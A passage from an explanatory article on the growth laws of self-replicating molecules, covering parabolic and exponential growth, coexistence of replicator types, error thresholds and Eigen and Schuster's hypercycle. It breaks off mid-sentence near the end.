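It might seem that a less sticky strand would always copy itself faster, but the formula for the rate constant shows otherwise. In Fellermann and Rasmussen's notation it is

k = k_L K_O² / √(2K_T)

Here k_L is the speed of joining, K_O measures how strongly one fragment binds to the template, and K_T is the pairing constant of two whole strands, written K above. Suppose a change of sequence makes each fragment bind ten times as strongly. For a given number of free strands, a hundred times as many templates then carry both fragments. But a whole strand is two fragments long, so its pairing constant also rises roughly a hundredfold, which cuts the number of free strands by a factor of about ten. Growth is therefore about ten times as fast, although p is still 1/2.

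This is why, in Fellermann and Rasmussen's model, cooling speeds up the growth of strands above a critical length, while warming speeds up the growth of shorter ones. The critical length was ten bases in their illustration, but they did not calibrate the model to experimental data. When strands are very long, however, separation replaces joining as the slowest step, and the growth rate falls towards zero as length increases further.

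Slow separation and product inhibition are easy to confuse because both involve two copies stuck together. Sakref and Rivoire (2024) distinguish them in *Design principles, growth laws, and competition of minimal autocatalysts*. In each round, a template loses some time waiting for its new copy to leave. That delay is the same however many copies exist, so it lowers the rate constant k but doesn't change the exponent p. A template also loses time whenever it binds a finished copy from the solution. This happens more often as copies accumulate, so it lowers p.

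The derivation of the square-root law assumed that pairs form and separate many times between rounds of copying. If pairs separate very slowly instead, nearly all copies are in pairs that have not yet separated for the first time, and hardly any free copies are left to block a template. Each pair then separates at a fixed rate, so growth is close to exponential even though almost all copies are paired. Growth is also nearly exponential if copies bind so weakly that they seldom stay paired.

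Sakref and Rivoire tested this in a computer model of two kinds of particle, A and B, that join into a unit AB, which in turn brings other As and Bs together. The growth order exceeded 0.9 over a large range of conditions, without enzymes or any outside help. The drawback is slower copying, because copying is fastest at the intermediate binding strengths where finished copies interfere most. These strengths hold the fragments long enough to react and still release the product. Raising the energy barrier to joining reduces this conflict between speed and growth order. They estimate that microscopic particles coated with DNA could copy themselves exponentially within hours, but this is a theoretical result from a model that assumes no complex larger than four particles forms.

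### Measuring growth orders in the laboratory

Günter von Kiedrowski reported the first self-replicating chemical system in 1986. In it, a DNA strand six bases long sped up its own formation from two pieces of three bases each. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry recall that analysis of the system revealed a kind of growth then unknown in chemistry, with a speed that rose with the square root of the amount of product. Studies of independent systems confirmed this pattern, and according to *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, almost all the systems tested in experiments have a growth order of about 1/2.

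Chemists measure the order, p, by preparing identical mixtures of fragments, adding a different amount of finished product to each as a seed, and recording how fast new product appears at first. The slope of a plot of the logarithm of this rate against the logarithm of the amount of seed is p. The background reaction, in which fragments join without a template, must be slow because it adds product at a rate that doesn't depend on the seed.

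Growth of order 1/2 traces a visible parabola only if the starting amount is close to zero. An experiment of 1991 demonstrated that curve.

Self-replicating peptides, short chains of amino acids, work on the same principle but with a more complicated template. In the system described in *Open Prebiotic Environments Drive Emergent Phenomena and Complex Behavior* (Wagner, Hochberg and colleagues, 2019), two peptides wind around each other in a coiled coil. The pair holds two shorter fragments side by side until they join, which leaves a bundle of three that must come apart. In the paper's simplest model, which has a single peptide as the template, growth ranges from parabolic to exponential depending on the rate constants. In *Approaching Exponential Growth with a Self-Replicating Peptide* (2002), Issac and Chmielewski used a shorter peptide whose copies held together less firmly, and the growth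 order came close to 1.

### Routes to exponential growth

Besides weakening the binding between copies, another remedy is to force them apart. Sakref and Rivoire list proposed external drives that include cycles of heat, light, mechanical stress, tides and magnetic fields. In *Surface-Promoted Replication and Exponential Amplification of DNA Analogues* (1998), Luther, Brandsch and von Kiedrowski fixed templates to a solid surface, let fragments bind and join there, released the copies, and fixed those to fresh surface as new templates. Strands attached to a surface cannot drift together and pair, so the number of templates can double in each round, but a chemist must carry out each round.

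The RNA enzymes in Lincoln and Joyce's *Self-Sustained Replication of an RNA Enzyme* (2009) replicate without such help. Each of the two enzymes joins two fragments to make the other, and the pair multiplied exponentially, doubling about every hour.

The most thoroughly measured case comes from Sijbren Otto's group in Groningen. In *Exponential self-replication enabled through a fibre elongation/breakage mechanism* (Colomb-Delsuc, Mattia and colleagues, 2015), the group dissolved a small peptide building block that links up into rings. At first most rings contained three or four blocks. When the researchers stirred the solution, six-block rings appeared and stacked into long fibres, whose ends promoted the formation of more six-block rings. Only the ends do this, so most rings in a growing fibre are inactive, much like templates bound in a double strand. Stirring breaks the fibres, and each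 break creates two new ends. Without agitation, no significant amount of six-block rings formed even after a month.

The group seeded four samples with ready-made fibres amounting to 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the building blocks. The measured growth order was 0.996, with a standard deviation of 0.166. That is about three standard deviations from 1/2, but the group acknowledges that the experiment alone cannot rule out growth slightly below exponential, so they also looked for evidence of the mechanism. Faster stirring shortened the fibres, from an average of 745 nanometres at 200 revolutions per minute to 97 at 1,500, and made the six-block rings appear sooner. The number of fibre ends is proportional to the amount of replicator only if the fibres' average length doesn't change. In a separate run at constant stirring, that length stayed essentially constant while the fibres' share of the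 material rose from 21 to 75 per cent.

Breakage makes growth exponential, as a simple calculation shows. Let M be the total material in fibres and N the number of fibres. Each fibre gains material at a rate g, so dM/dt = gN. Each unit of material breaks at a rate b, so dN/dt = bM. Eventually both M and N grow exponentially at the rate √(gb), and the average length M/N settles at √(g/b). In this simplified model, quadrupling the breakage rate halves the average length and doubles the growth rate, which matches the direction of the stirring results.

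Colomb-Delsuc and colleagues' own, more detailed simulation gave a growth order of 1.000. When they switched breakage off, the order fell to about 0.5. This matches the square-root law only by coincidence, because pairing does not cause it. If new fibres start at a constant rate and none break, the number of ends rises in proportion to time. The amount of replicator then rises with time squared, so its growth rate is proportional to its own square root. A measured order of 1/2 therefore does not prove that copies are pairing up.

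| System | Growth order | What removed or reduced the inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Six-base DNA strand (1986) | about 1/2 | nothing |
| Shortened peptide (2002) | close to 1 | copies bind each other less firmly |
| DNA on a surface (1998) | exponential from round to round | chemists release the copies and fix them apart |
| Pair of RNA enzymes (2009) | exponential | the enzymes separate without outside help |
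| Peptide fibres, stirred (2015) | 0.996 ± 0.166 | stirring breaks fibres and exposes new ends |
| Peptide fibres, simulated without breakage | about 0.5 | nothing |
| Two-particle units, simulated (2024) | above 0.9 in many conditions | very weak or very strong binding |

More recent DNA work has focused on how strongly the product binds to the template. *Information propagation through enzyme-free catalytic templating of DNA dimerization with weak product inhibition* (2025) describes a template that joins DNA strands into pairs without an enzyme and is only weakly inhibited by its products. The stated aim is to build other complex molecules from a few components, so the design could be part of a replicator, but the paper does not measure one.

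### Competition experiments

Competition is a second, indirect sign of the growth order, since exponential growers that share one resource should exclude one another. Otto's group reported such exclusion in a preprint, *Competitive Exclusion among Self-Replicating Molecules Curtails the Tendency of Chemistry to Diversify* (2024). In each of two systems, three families of replicators arose, largely by chance, from a mixture of two building blocks. The researchers then repeatedly transferred the mixture, so that replication was combined with destruction. Only one family survived when all of them relied on both building blocks to the same extent, but two coexisted when one preferred the first block and the other preferred the second.

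Exponential growth predicts this result, but one replicator can exclude others without having a growth order of 1. In Sakref and Rivoire's simulations, some replicators drove out others although none had an order of exactly 1. The way replicators are destroyed also affects which ones win. *Light‐Driven Competitive Selection in a Protein‐Catalyzed Dissipative Peptide Replication* describes an experiment on replicators held together by disulfide bonds, in which light generated a reactive form of oxygen inside a flow reactor. Under these conditions, the mixture shifted towards the replicator that forms fastest.

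## How far sub-exponential growth protects diversity

The claim that every type survives under sub-exponential growth dates from 1989, when Eörs Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih examined how the square-root law affects competition between self-copying strands. In 1997, Varga and Szathmáry proved that the balanced mixture is globally stable, so a reactor reaches it from any starting amounts as long as every type is present at the start. Their proof covers replicators that follow the square-root law exactly and differ only in their rate constants. Researchers later studied how much of the result holds when strands decay, pair with other types, become scarce or copy themselves with errors. Meszéna and Szathmáry recall that Szathmáry and Gladkih had already noticed one limit, which is that strands inhibit themselves only if they are concentrated enough to meet.

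### Strands that decay

In 1999 Shneior Lifson and Hanna Lifson added decay to the model, since molecules in water eventually fall apart. They concluded that the fittest type then displaces all the others. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, and then István Scheuring and Szathmáry, replied that the types coexist again if double strands decay as well as single ones.

Meszéna and Szathmáry explain the disagreement by counting the copies that a strand makes in its lifetime. Szathmáry was a party to the dispute, but the argument is easy to check. If pairs never decay, a strand in a pair can neither copy nor decay until the pair separates, so pairing delays its copies without reducing their number. A common type, whose strands spend most of their time in pairs, then has no lasting disadvantage against a rare one, and the better copier wins. If pairs do decay, a strand can decay before it can copy again.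 The more common a type becomes, the fewer copies each of its strands leaves, which gives rare types an advantage.

The size of this effect follows from their equations. Let one type, the resident, fill the vessel, with a share f of its strands in pairs. Let q be the decay rate of pairs divided by the decay rate of free strands. For every free strand the resident has f/(1−f) strands in pairs, and each free strand must make enough copies to replace losses from both groups. A rare newcomer has almost no pairs and needs to replace only its free strands. If pairs separate quickly, the newcomer can therefore grow whenever its rate constant exceeds the resident's multiplied by

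1 / (1 + q f/(1−f))

| Resident's strands in pairs | Pairs never decay (q = 0) | Pairs decay a tenth as fast as free strands (q = 0.1) | Pairs decay as fast as free strands (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 53% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% | 9% | 1% |

Each entry is the lowest rate constant, as a percentage of the resident's, at which a newcomer can enter. With q = 0, the Lifsons' result, a newcomer must have a higher rate constant than the resident. With q = 1, the threshold is the share of the resident's strands that are free and working. Meszéna and Szathmáry point out that the outflow of a reactor has the same effect as equal decay, because it carries away free strands and pairs alike. The Lifsons' result therefore holds only where almost nothing removes pairs. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry suggested an intermediate case, a chromatography column, in which liquid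 flows past a solid material. If pairs bind to the material more firmly than free strands do, the liquid removes both but removes free strands faster.

Meszéna and Szathmáry call the range of slower types that can coexist with the best one its "shadow". They simulated evolution by letting mutation raise or lower the rate constant in small steps. A tail of slower types formed behind the best type. Coexistence slowed the loss of these inferior types, but the whole group still moved towards higher rate constants as better mutants arrived. The shadow shrinks as more types share it, because each becomes rarer and forms fewer pairs. In the limit of infinitely many, infinitely similar types, its width is zero.

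### Limited by their own numbers

The original claim left out another condition besides decay. For types to coexist, each type's own numbers must limit its growth more than its rivals' numbers do.

Suppose two parabolic types have rate constants of 0.10 and 0.05. If each pairs only with its own kind, its relative growth rate is its rate constant divided by the square root of its own amount, and the two settle at a ratio of 4 to 1. If every strand pairs equally readily with every other, the relative growth rate is the rate constant divided by the square root of the total. With 100 units in the vessel, the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent a year, however the units are divided between the types. The weaker type's relative growth rate doesn't rise as it becomes rare, so the stronger type takes over. The mixture as a whole can still grow parabolically, so a measured growth order of 1/2 does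 not show that competitors will coexist.

Real strands fall between these extremes because strands with similar sequences can also pair, though usually more loosely. Meszéna and Szathmáry simulated this by giving each type a position on a line. Types in the middle copied fastest, and pairs separated more easily the further apart their members were on the line. When pairing depended only weakly on similarity, the population evolved to the fastest type and stayed there. When it depended more strongly on similarity, the population split into branches, which moved apart until strands from different branches hardly paired.

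Kovács and colleagues note that two long strands differing in only a few bases may pair with each other as easily as with their own kind. Only their combined amount then grows sub-exponentially, and the faster one still eliminates the slower. Self-inhibition thus protects clearly different types better than it protects near-copies.

A general rule in ecology covers both cases. The number of species that can coexist at equilibrium is at most the number of factors, such as food, that limit them and that they in turn affect. Parabolic types that pair only with their own kind add one factor each, whereas types that pair at random add only one between them. Exponential replicators can also satisfy the rule by needing different foods. *A Necessary Condition for Coexistence of Autocatalytic Replicators in a Prebiotic Environment* (Hernandez and Grover, 2013) models two replicators that grow in proportion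 to their own amounts and use two building blocks in different proportions. Nearly 1.7 per cent of the parameter sets met the paper's condition for coexistence, and about half of those led to coexistence. Coexistence without self-inhibition was therefore possible in this model but uncommon.

### The infinite growth rate of a vanishing type

In *A Radically New Way to Tune Compound Interest*, Szathmáry attributes the survival of everybody to the square-root law, under which a type's relative growth rate rises without limit as its abundance falls toward zero. No real strand can replicate at an unlimited rate.

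In *Molecular Replicator Dynamics*, Stadler and Stadler (2002) replaced the square-root law with one derived from the steps of template copying. Under their law, a scarce type grows at a fixed maximum rate per strand, and growth follows the square-root law only at high concentrations. They found that a mixture of types always reaches a single equilibrium, but some types may be missing from it. A type survives only if its maximum growth rate exceeds the mixture's average output per strand, so the types with the lowest maximum rates die out first. The strength of self-inhibition affects how many types die out, but not the order.

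The simple pairing model, in which K measures how readily strands pair, shows what concentration a weaker type needs. If its maximum growth rate is a fraction s of the resident's, it survives only when the total concentration exceeds

(1−s) / (2K s²)

With K = 1, a type 90 per cent as fast as the resident survives above a concentration of about 0.06. A type half as fast needs a concentration of 1, one a tenth as fast needs 45, and one a hundredth as fast needs about 5,000. Under the square-root law, all four would survive at any concentration.

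In dilute solution, even strands that inhibit themselves undergo ordinary selection, and more types survive as the concentration rises. Stadler and Stadler's calculations with 10 to 10,000 types show this transition, and with more types, a higher concentration is needed for the same fraction to survive. They argue that intermediate concentrations would have suited the origin of life, because selection there removes useless mutants but lets unrelated replicators survive, which could later cooperate.

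### Small populations and copying errors

Equations for concentrations also leave out chance, which can eliminate a rare type when there are only a thousand molecules. In *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024) simulated individual strands, with random copying, pairing and separation. They began with ten types, each ten bases long, and every new strand replaced an existing one chosen at random. A type counted as surviving if it made up at least 0.1 per cent of the population near the end. The table gives the average share of the ten types that survived in 50 runs.

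| Fastest type compared with slowest | 1,000 strands | 10,000 strands | 100,000 strands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times as fast | 44% | 78% | 87% |
| 10 times as fast | 30% | 56% | 62% |
| 19 times as fast | 26% | 48% | 60% |

Exponential growth would leave one type, or 10 per cent, so parabolic growth preserved some diversity in every case, but seldom all of it. Chance explains only part of the loss, because the strands also differed in their bases. G and C bind each other more firmly than A and U (which replaces T in RNA), so strands rich in G and C spend more time in pairs. In all nine combinations, the survivors contained less G and C on average than the types that died out. Strands of different types could also pair with each other. When Paczkó and colleagues gave every type the same proportion of G and C and prevented such cross-pairing, all ten survived in a population of 10,000 despite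 a tenfold difference in copying speed, and chance fluctuations had a negligible effect. This supports the condition that each type must limit itself, but they report the test only for 10,000 strands, not for 1,000, where chance matters most.

In Eigen's model of exponential growth, a sequence that copies itself A times as fast as its mutants survives only if at least 1/A of its copies are free of errors. Below this limit, called the error threshold, selection can't maintain the sequence and its information is lost. In Paczkó and colleagues' equations for an infinite parabolic population, the faster-copying sequence survives at any copying accuracy above zero.

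There are two reasons to be cautious about that result. First, the equations use the square-root law, so a sequence's growth rate per copy rises without limit as it becomes rare, which doesn't happen with real strands. Second, the contrast with exponential growth depends on ignoring back mutation, in which a mutant changes back into the original. When Paczkó and colleagues included it, the threshold disappeared from the exponential model too. Parabolic growth still had a smaller advantage, keeping the superior sequence at a higher concentration when back mutations were rare.

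Their simulation of finite populations did have a practical limit on the error rate. When 1, 5, 10 and 15 per cent of bases were copied wrongly, an average of 65, 61, 44 and 16 per cent of the types survived, respectively. At 15 per cent the original sequences had almost vanished among their mutants. Paczkó and colleagues compare this with a rule of thumb that the tolerable error rate is one divided by the strand's length, or 10 per cent for ten bases, though they call the comparison a serious oversimplification. The simulation's own penalties allow a closer comparison. A strand with one error copied itself a fifth as fast as the original, and one with two errors a twentieth as fast, so the original had at least a fivefold advantage. Exponential growers would reach their limit when a fifth of the copies are perfect, which for ten bases happens at an error rate of about 15 per cent, since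 0.85^10 is roughly 0.2.

The simulation therefore doesn't show clearly that parabolic growers tolerate more errors than exponential ones would. It does show that several types can persist at an error rate of 10 per cent, whereas exponential competition for one resource would leave a single type and its mutants. The journal's editors judged the evidence for a milder error threshold convincing, which seems generous. Error tolerance matters because Paczkó and colleagues cite an average error rate of about 17 per cent for copying without enzymes, which better mixtures of building blocks might bring below 10 per cent. A referee noted in a published review that the work is purely theoretical and that experiments on parabolic replication are due.

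### Ten types and one exponential competitor

Kovács and colleagues' model of 2026 follows free strands and pairs separately and doesn't assume that the two are in balance. Each type has three constants. Free strands of the same type pair at a rate a, pairs separate at a rate b, and free strands copy themselves at a rate c. Every new copy starts out bound to its template. A rare type grows exponentially, and with the food concentration set to 1 its rate is

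λ = ½ [√((b+c)² + 4bc) − (b+c)]

For b = 7 and c = 3.6, λ is 2.0. λ is always lower than both b and c, because each round requires copying and then separation.

In a balanced mixture, every type grows at the rate φ at which the outflow removes it, and a newcomer can enter if its λ exceeds φ. A successful newcomer usually raises φ, and every resident whose λ is below the new value dies out. The newcomer's pairing rate a doesn't affect whether it can enter, but a newcomer that seldom forms pairs raises φ more and so eliminates more residents. The final community is the same whatever order the types arrive in, and no other type in the collection can invade it.

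Kovács and colleagues illustrate the model with ten types whose λ runs from 1.24 to 2.59. Type 3, with λ = 2.0, ranks sixth. A second version differs only in that the free strands of type 3 cannot pair, so type 3 grows exponentially. Solving their equilibrium equations with these constants gives the following results.

| Total concentration | Survivors, all types sub-exponential | Type 3's share | Survivors, type 3 exponential | Type 3's share |
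|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 2% | 6 | 18% |
| 2 | 10 | 9% | 6 | 90% |
| 20 | 10 | 9% | 6 | 99% |

When all ten types grow sub-exponentially, only the fastest is present at very low concentrations, and the others join in order of their λ. The tenth can enter only when the total concentration reaches about 1.9. Sub-exponential growth therefore doesn't guarantee that every type survives at every concentration.

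Making type 3 exponential changes the pattern because type 3 then sets the equilibrium value of φ. Its growth rate per strand is 2.0 at any concentration, so it multiplies when φ is below 2.0 and declines when φ is above, and equilibrium requires φ to be exactly 2.0. The amount of each sub-exponential type depends only on φ, so these amounts are fixed too. The five types that copy themselves faster than type 3 hold about 0.21 between them, whether the total is 2 or 20, and type 3 takes the rest. The four slower types die out.

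One of the five holds only about 0.0025, or 0.1 per cent of a total of 2. Kovács and colleagues expect fluctuations to eliminate such scarce types eventually, which would leave only the exponential replicator. Their equations contain no random loss, so this is an inference.

Kovács and colleagues found that raising the total concentration of strands increases the number of surviving types, while raising the concentration of food generally reduces it. A strand can enter a pair by meeting another free strand of its type or by copying itself. Meetings limit a type's growth because they become more frequent as the type becomes more common. Copying becomes more frequent when food is plentiful, but it affects rare and common types equally. Abundant food therefore makes self-limitation less important, and eventually the type whose pairs separate fastest excludes the others.

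Paczkó and colleagues found that a low inflow of building blocks left a single type in their simulation when speeds differed widely and pairs decayed quickly. This is consistent with the seemingly opposite result of Kovács and colleagues, because food plays a different role in each study. In Paczkó and colleagues' reactor, a lower inflow also shrank the population, so a larger share of the strands was free, which would have weakened their self-limitation. Kovács and colleagues kept the total fixed and changed only the food around it. When they let the inflow determine the total, richer inflow allowed more types to survive.

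### When growth orders differ

In Kovács and colleagues' example, an exponential replicator drives out slower sub-exponential ones, which Sakref and Rivoire had concluded is impossible in principle.

In both models, however, sub-exponential types exclude an exponential one when there is too little material. In Sakref and Rivoire's equations, an exponential type can enter a vessel that already contains a sub-exponential one only if the inflow exceeds the sum of two amounts: the food level at which the exponential type can maintain itself, and the stock of sub-exponential replicator that this food level supports. With both rate constants and the outflow rate set to 1, each amount is 1 unit, so the inflow must exceed 2. In Kovács and colleagues' example, the exponential type 3 can't enter until the total exceeds the 0.21 that its five faster rivals hold.

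Above it, the exponential type also takes all of any further increase in food in both models. In Sakref and Rivoire's equations, raising the inflow from 3 to 10 raises the exponential replicator from 1 unit to 8 and leaves the other at 1. Sakref and Rivoire emphasised exclusion at low food levels, and Kovács and colleagues emphasised dominance at high ones, but the same balance produces both.

The growth rate of a scarce sub-exponential type has no upper limit under Sakref and Rivoire's power law, but it can't exceed λ in Kovács and colleagues' model. In that model, if the exponential type keeps φ above a rival's λ, the rival shrinks however rare it becomes. This is why the four slow types disappear from the table.

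The limit is the better assumption for strands that inhibit themselves by pairing, as Sakref and Rivoire accept. Even so, a newly formed exponential replicator that copies slowly may be unable to enter a dilute mixture of faster sub-exponential ones.

### Sublinear growth in ecosystems

The claim has returned in ecology, where researchers have long disagreed about whether communities with more species are more stable or less. Hatton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that if populations grow sublinearly (ecologists' name for growth with p below 1), communities with many species are more likely to be stable. This reverses the traditional result, in which stability requires the number of species to stay fairly small. Kovács and colleagues report that other ecologists contest this explanation and that the evidence for sublinear growth in real populations is controversial. They add two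 objections drawn from chemistry. First, no animal or plant can multiply infinitely fast when it is rare, so a model that permits this will overstate how many species can coexist. Second, even if every species in a forest grew sublinearly, ecologists would still have to show that each one inhibits itself more than it inhibits the others. Trees that all shade one another, for example, could slow each other's growth as much as their own, and the strongest competitor could then displace the rest.

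## Hyperbolic growth and selection that cannot be undone

Strands that stick to their own copies grow more slowly per strand as they become common. If copies instead help make more copies, growth per strand speeds up as they become common, and an established type can hold its place against a better one. Eigen and Schuster built their account of early life on this effect.

### Copying that needs two partners

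A strand that can copy itself only with help from a second strand has p = 2, because doubling the number of strands in a stirred vessel quadruples the rate at which pairs meet. The same holds for two types that help each other, as long as their proportions stay constant. If copying needed three strands at once, p would be 3.

The mathematician Vito Volterra made a similar point about animals. If males and females meet at random, meetings rise with the square of the population, so births per head are higher where animals are common. Conversely, sexual species are less able to reproduce at low density, which is known as the Allee effect (Scheuring, Czárán and colleagues, 2003, *Spatial Models of Prebiotic Evolution*). Once mates are easy to find, further crowding no longer raises births per head, so animal populations do not grow hyperbolically for long.

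Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two kinds of molecules that help each other multiply. Each molecule filled one site on a grid, and a new copy needed an empty site nearby. When copying was slow, the molecules had time to mix, and their numbers followed the hyperbolic equation until the grid was full. When copying was fast, they formed one crowded cluster, and only those at the edge had room to multiply. Their numbers then rose with the square of time, as in parabolic growth. So molecules that need each other to multiply grow hyperbolically only if they mix quickly enough and have space.

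### Copying errors and the length of a gene

Eigen and Schuster wanted to solve a problem about information. Under exponential growth, the error threshold also limits the length of a sequence, because a longer one has more places for an error. The greatest length is roughly

ln A / μ

where A is again the sequence's copying advantage over its mutants, and μ is the chance of an error per base. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a 2.7-fold advantage, the example in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, the limit is 100 bases. A hundredfold advantage would raise it only to about 460, because the formula uses the logarithm of A.

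Eigen and Schuster (1982), in *Stages of Emerging Life*, also estimate a limit of about 100 bases or somewhat fewer for copying without enzymes. They base this on an experiment from Leslie Orgel's laboratory, in which a template made only of C took up the wrong base once in 200 times. This was a best case, because G and C bind more firmly than A and U. Scheuring and colleagues assume error rates of 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the longest sequence that could last had some dozens of bases. The simplest RNA viruses have more than 4,000, and even they depend on a host cell.

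Accurate copying needs an enzyme, but encoding an enzyme takes a long sequence, which only accurate copying can preserve. Biologists call this Eigen's paradox. The information could be split among several strands, each short enough to survive inaccurate copying. However, strands that grow exponentially on the same building blocks compete until only one is left.

### The hypercycle

Eigen and Schuster's solution was to link the strands in a ring. In a hypercycle, strand 1 helps strand 2 to copy itself, strand 2 helps strand 3, and so on until the last strand helps strand 1. Nobody knew at the time that RNA could act as an enzyme, so in their full version each strand carries the instructions for a protein, and the protein does the helping. The simpler version leaves the proteins out. If xᵢ is the amount of strand i, its equation is

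dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ xᵢ + kᵢ xᵢ xᵢ₋₁ − φ xᵢ

Here aᵢ is the rate at which strand i copies itself unaided, kᵢ measures how much the previous strand helps it, and φ is again the fraction that the outflow removes. For strand 1, the previous strand is the last in the ring. At high concentrations the unaided term is small enough to ignore.

The members of a ring coexist because no strand's relative growth rate depends on its own amount, apart from the outflow they all share. In a ring of two with k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.1, the relative growth rate of strand 1 is 0.2 x₂ and that of strand 2 is 0.1 x₁, each minus the same outflow. If strand 1 becomes too common, the extra copies speed up strand 2 but not strand 1, so the ratio returns to 2 to 1. Eigen and Schuster show that two types that can help themselves and each other coexist only if each helps the other more than it helps itself. If each helps itself more,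 one eliminates the other, and which one survives depends on the starting amounts.

According to *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, rings of up to four equally helpful members settle at steady amounts, while in rings of five or more the amounts rise and fall in turn. In a long ring, some members become very scarce at the low point of each swing, and losing one of them would destroy the whole ring.

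A ring at balance behaves like a single replicator. All its members then share one relative growth rate g, so the helper of strand i must be present in the amount g/kᵢ. Adding up these amounts gives the ring's total, C, and therefore

g = qC, where 1/q = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … + 1/kₙ

Without outflow, the ring's total C grows at a rate of qC², which is hyperbolic growth with p = 2 and rate constant q. If all n members have the same k, then q = k/n, so longer rings grow more slowly from the same total.

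The members of two separate rings help only members of their own ring, so the condition for coexistence holds within each ring but not between the two. The ring with the larger product of q and C wins.

### Why a better newcomer fails

Suppose ring A has a q of 0.1 and fills 99 per cent of a vessel, and ring B has a q of 0.2 and fills the remaining 1 per cent. The total amount is 1 and time is in years. B's strands rarely meet, so each produces copies at a rate of 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 per cent a year, while each of A's does so at 9.9 per cent. The outflow removes 9.8 per cent of everything a year, so B halves about every seven years, although its strands help each other twice as well. With exponential growth and the same constants, B would grow by about 10 per cent a year.

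The next table shows how many strands a newcomer needs to win in a vessel that holds a million, calculated from the threshold for p = 2.

| Newcomer's q compared with the resident's | Share of the vessel it must exceed | Number of strands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 48% | 476,000 |
| 2 times | 33% | 333,000 |
| 10 times | 9% | 91,000 |
| 100 times | 1% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1,000 |

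A new mutant starts as one strand, so mutation alone can't produce these numbers. Eigen and Schuster call the result once-for-ever selection. Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, add that even large fluctuations among a winning ring's members usually don't weaken it enough to let a rival in. They attribute this robustness to exponential growth, but it depends on the square of C in their equation for competing rings.

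Other writers use the phrase "survival of the first", but arriving first helps only if it leads to larger numbers. A ring that formed early but stayed small would still lose to a later one that somehow started large.

The lock protects a ring from rival rings, but it doesn't stop the ring itself from evolving. Suppose a mutant of strand 2 is copied 10 per cent faster than the old version with the same help from strand 1. Both versions rely on the same abundant helper, so their ratio changes at a constant percentage, as under exponential growth. Starting from one in a million, the mutant becomes as common as the old version after the outflow has replaced the vessel's contents about 140 times. A mutant that gives better help to strand 3 has no such advantage, because it isn't copied any faster than the old version. Selection within a ring therefore favours strands that are good at receiving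 help, which is how parasites get in.

### One genetic code and one handedness

In *Emergence of the Hypercycle* (1979), Eigen and Schuster ask why millions of species exist but only one basic molecular machinery. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code, which matches triplets of bases to amino acids, and only one of the two mirror-image forms in which most amino acids and sugars can exist. Eigen and Schuster proposed that this machinery arose while growth was hyperbolic, so the first system to become common shut out all later ones, even better ones.

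The argument applies especially well to handedness. Two mirror-image chemistries are equally efficient, apart from a minute physical difference, so survival of the fittest would not favor either. Hyperbolic growth widens any small difference in their numbers until only one form is left, and chance at the start determines which.

Hypercycles are not the only process that could do this. Könnyű and Czárán (2013), in *Spatial aspects of prebiotic replicator coexistence and community stability*, mention mineral surfaces as a possible cause. *Conditions for the origin of homochirality in primordial catalytic reaction networks* (2023) compares many arrangements of catalysts, of which hypercycles are only one type. In 1995 the chemist Kenso Soai and his colleagues reported a reaction that has no ring of replicators, but whose product speeds up its own formation and turns a slight excess of one hand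 into a large one.

The argument is weaker for the genetic code, because codes can differ in quality and there are other explanations for why only one is left. If all living things descend from one population, they inherited its code, and ordinary exponential competition could have eliminated the others. Francis Crick argued in 1968 that the code was a "frozen accident", because once cells had many proteins, any change to the code would have altered nearly all of them at once and killed the cell. Other biologists think that chemical attraction between amino acids and bases shaped the code, or that selection favoured codes in which a copying error tends to substitute a similar amino acid.

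Crick's explanation and Eigen and Schuster's both allow a mediocre code to survive. In Crick's, a rival code fails because switching to it is harmful, however common it is, whereas in Eigen and Schuster's it fails because it is rare. A few exceptions to the standard code support Crick's explanation. Human mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing compartments, use a slightly different code to make only 13 proteins, so a change there would have done little harm. But these exceptions arose long after the origin of life, so they are weak evidence about how the code first spread. Cells today multiply exponentially, so the rarity of rival codes can't protect the standard code now, even if it did at the beginning.

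### Parasites and short cuts

A selfish parasite accepts help from one member of a ring and gives none to the next. Scheuring and colleagues write that the parasite drains the ring until only the parasite remains, while Szostak and colleagues consider such mutants harmless because the other members grow nonlinearly. Each claim holds in some cases. The parasite and the member it resembles depend on the same helper, so the ratio between them changes in proportion to the difference between their k values. A parasite that responds less well to the help than that member dies out. One that responds better replaces the member, and the next strand in the ring then loses its helper.

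Parasites of this more dangerous sort seem likely to arise. In an experiment by Sol Spiegelman that Eigen and Schuster describe, a virus's RNA multiplied in test tubes with plenty of its copying enzyme. Over repeated transfers to fresh tubes, shorter strands that were copied faster took over, and these could no longer infect bacteria. Under these conditions, a strand gained no advantage from keeping its useful functions.

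A short-cut parasite skips its proper successor and helps a strand further along the ring, so the members in between drop out. According to Scheuring and colleagues, a series of short cuts ends with a single strand that helps itself and has lost most of the ring's information. A shorter ring also has the advantage over a separate, longer one if their totals and k values are equal, because q is k/n.

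Parasites and short cuts destroy an established ring without replacing it with a better one. In *The Hypercycle*, Eigen and Schuster (1978) found that the networks they studied needed hypercyclic organisation to keep information stable. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* judges the hypercycle to be probably the worst of the popular models on almost all of the paper's criteria, including stability against mutants.

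### Space and compartments

The lock-in shown in the table assumes that every strand can meet every other, but on a surface, strands meet mainly their neighbours. In 1991, Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg simulated hypercycles on a grid, where the hypercycles formed rotating spirals that drove selfish parasites out to the edge. Könnyű and Czárán report that such hypercycles resist selfish parasites but not short cuts. Scheuring and colleagues expect short cuts to reduce a hypercycle to four members, at which point the spirals and their protection against parasites would disappear.

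The spirals don't make a ring easier to improve. According to the encyclopedia article *Hypercycle (chemistry)*, a new strand persists only if it appears near the core of a spiral, where a parasite would also do the most harm. Selection therefore remains once-for-ever in that model.

For two simple types that each help their own kind, however, limited mixing makes a great difference. A newcomer can be rare in the whole vessel but common in one patch, and there its strands meet one another. If both types move about equally and the total density is the same everywhere, the share u of the newcomer at any point changes through copying at the rate

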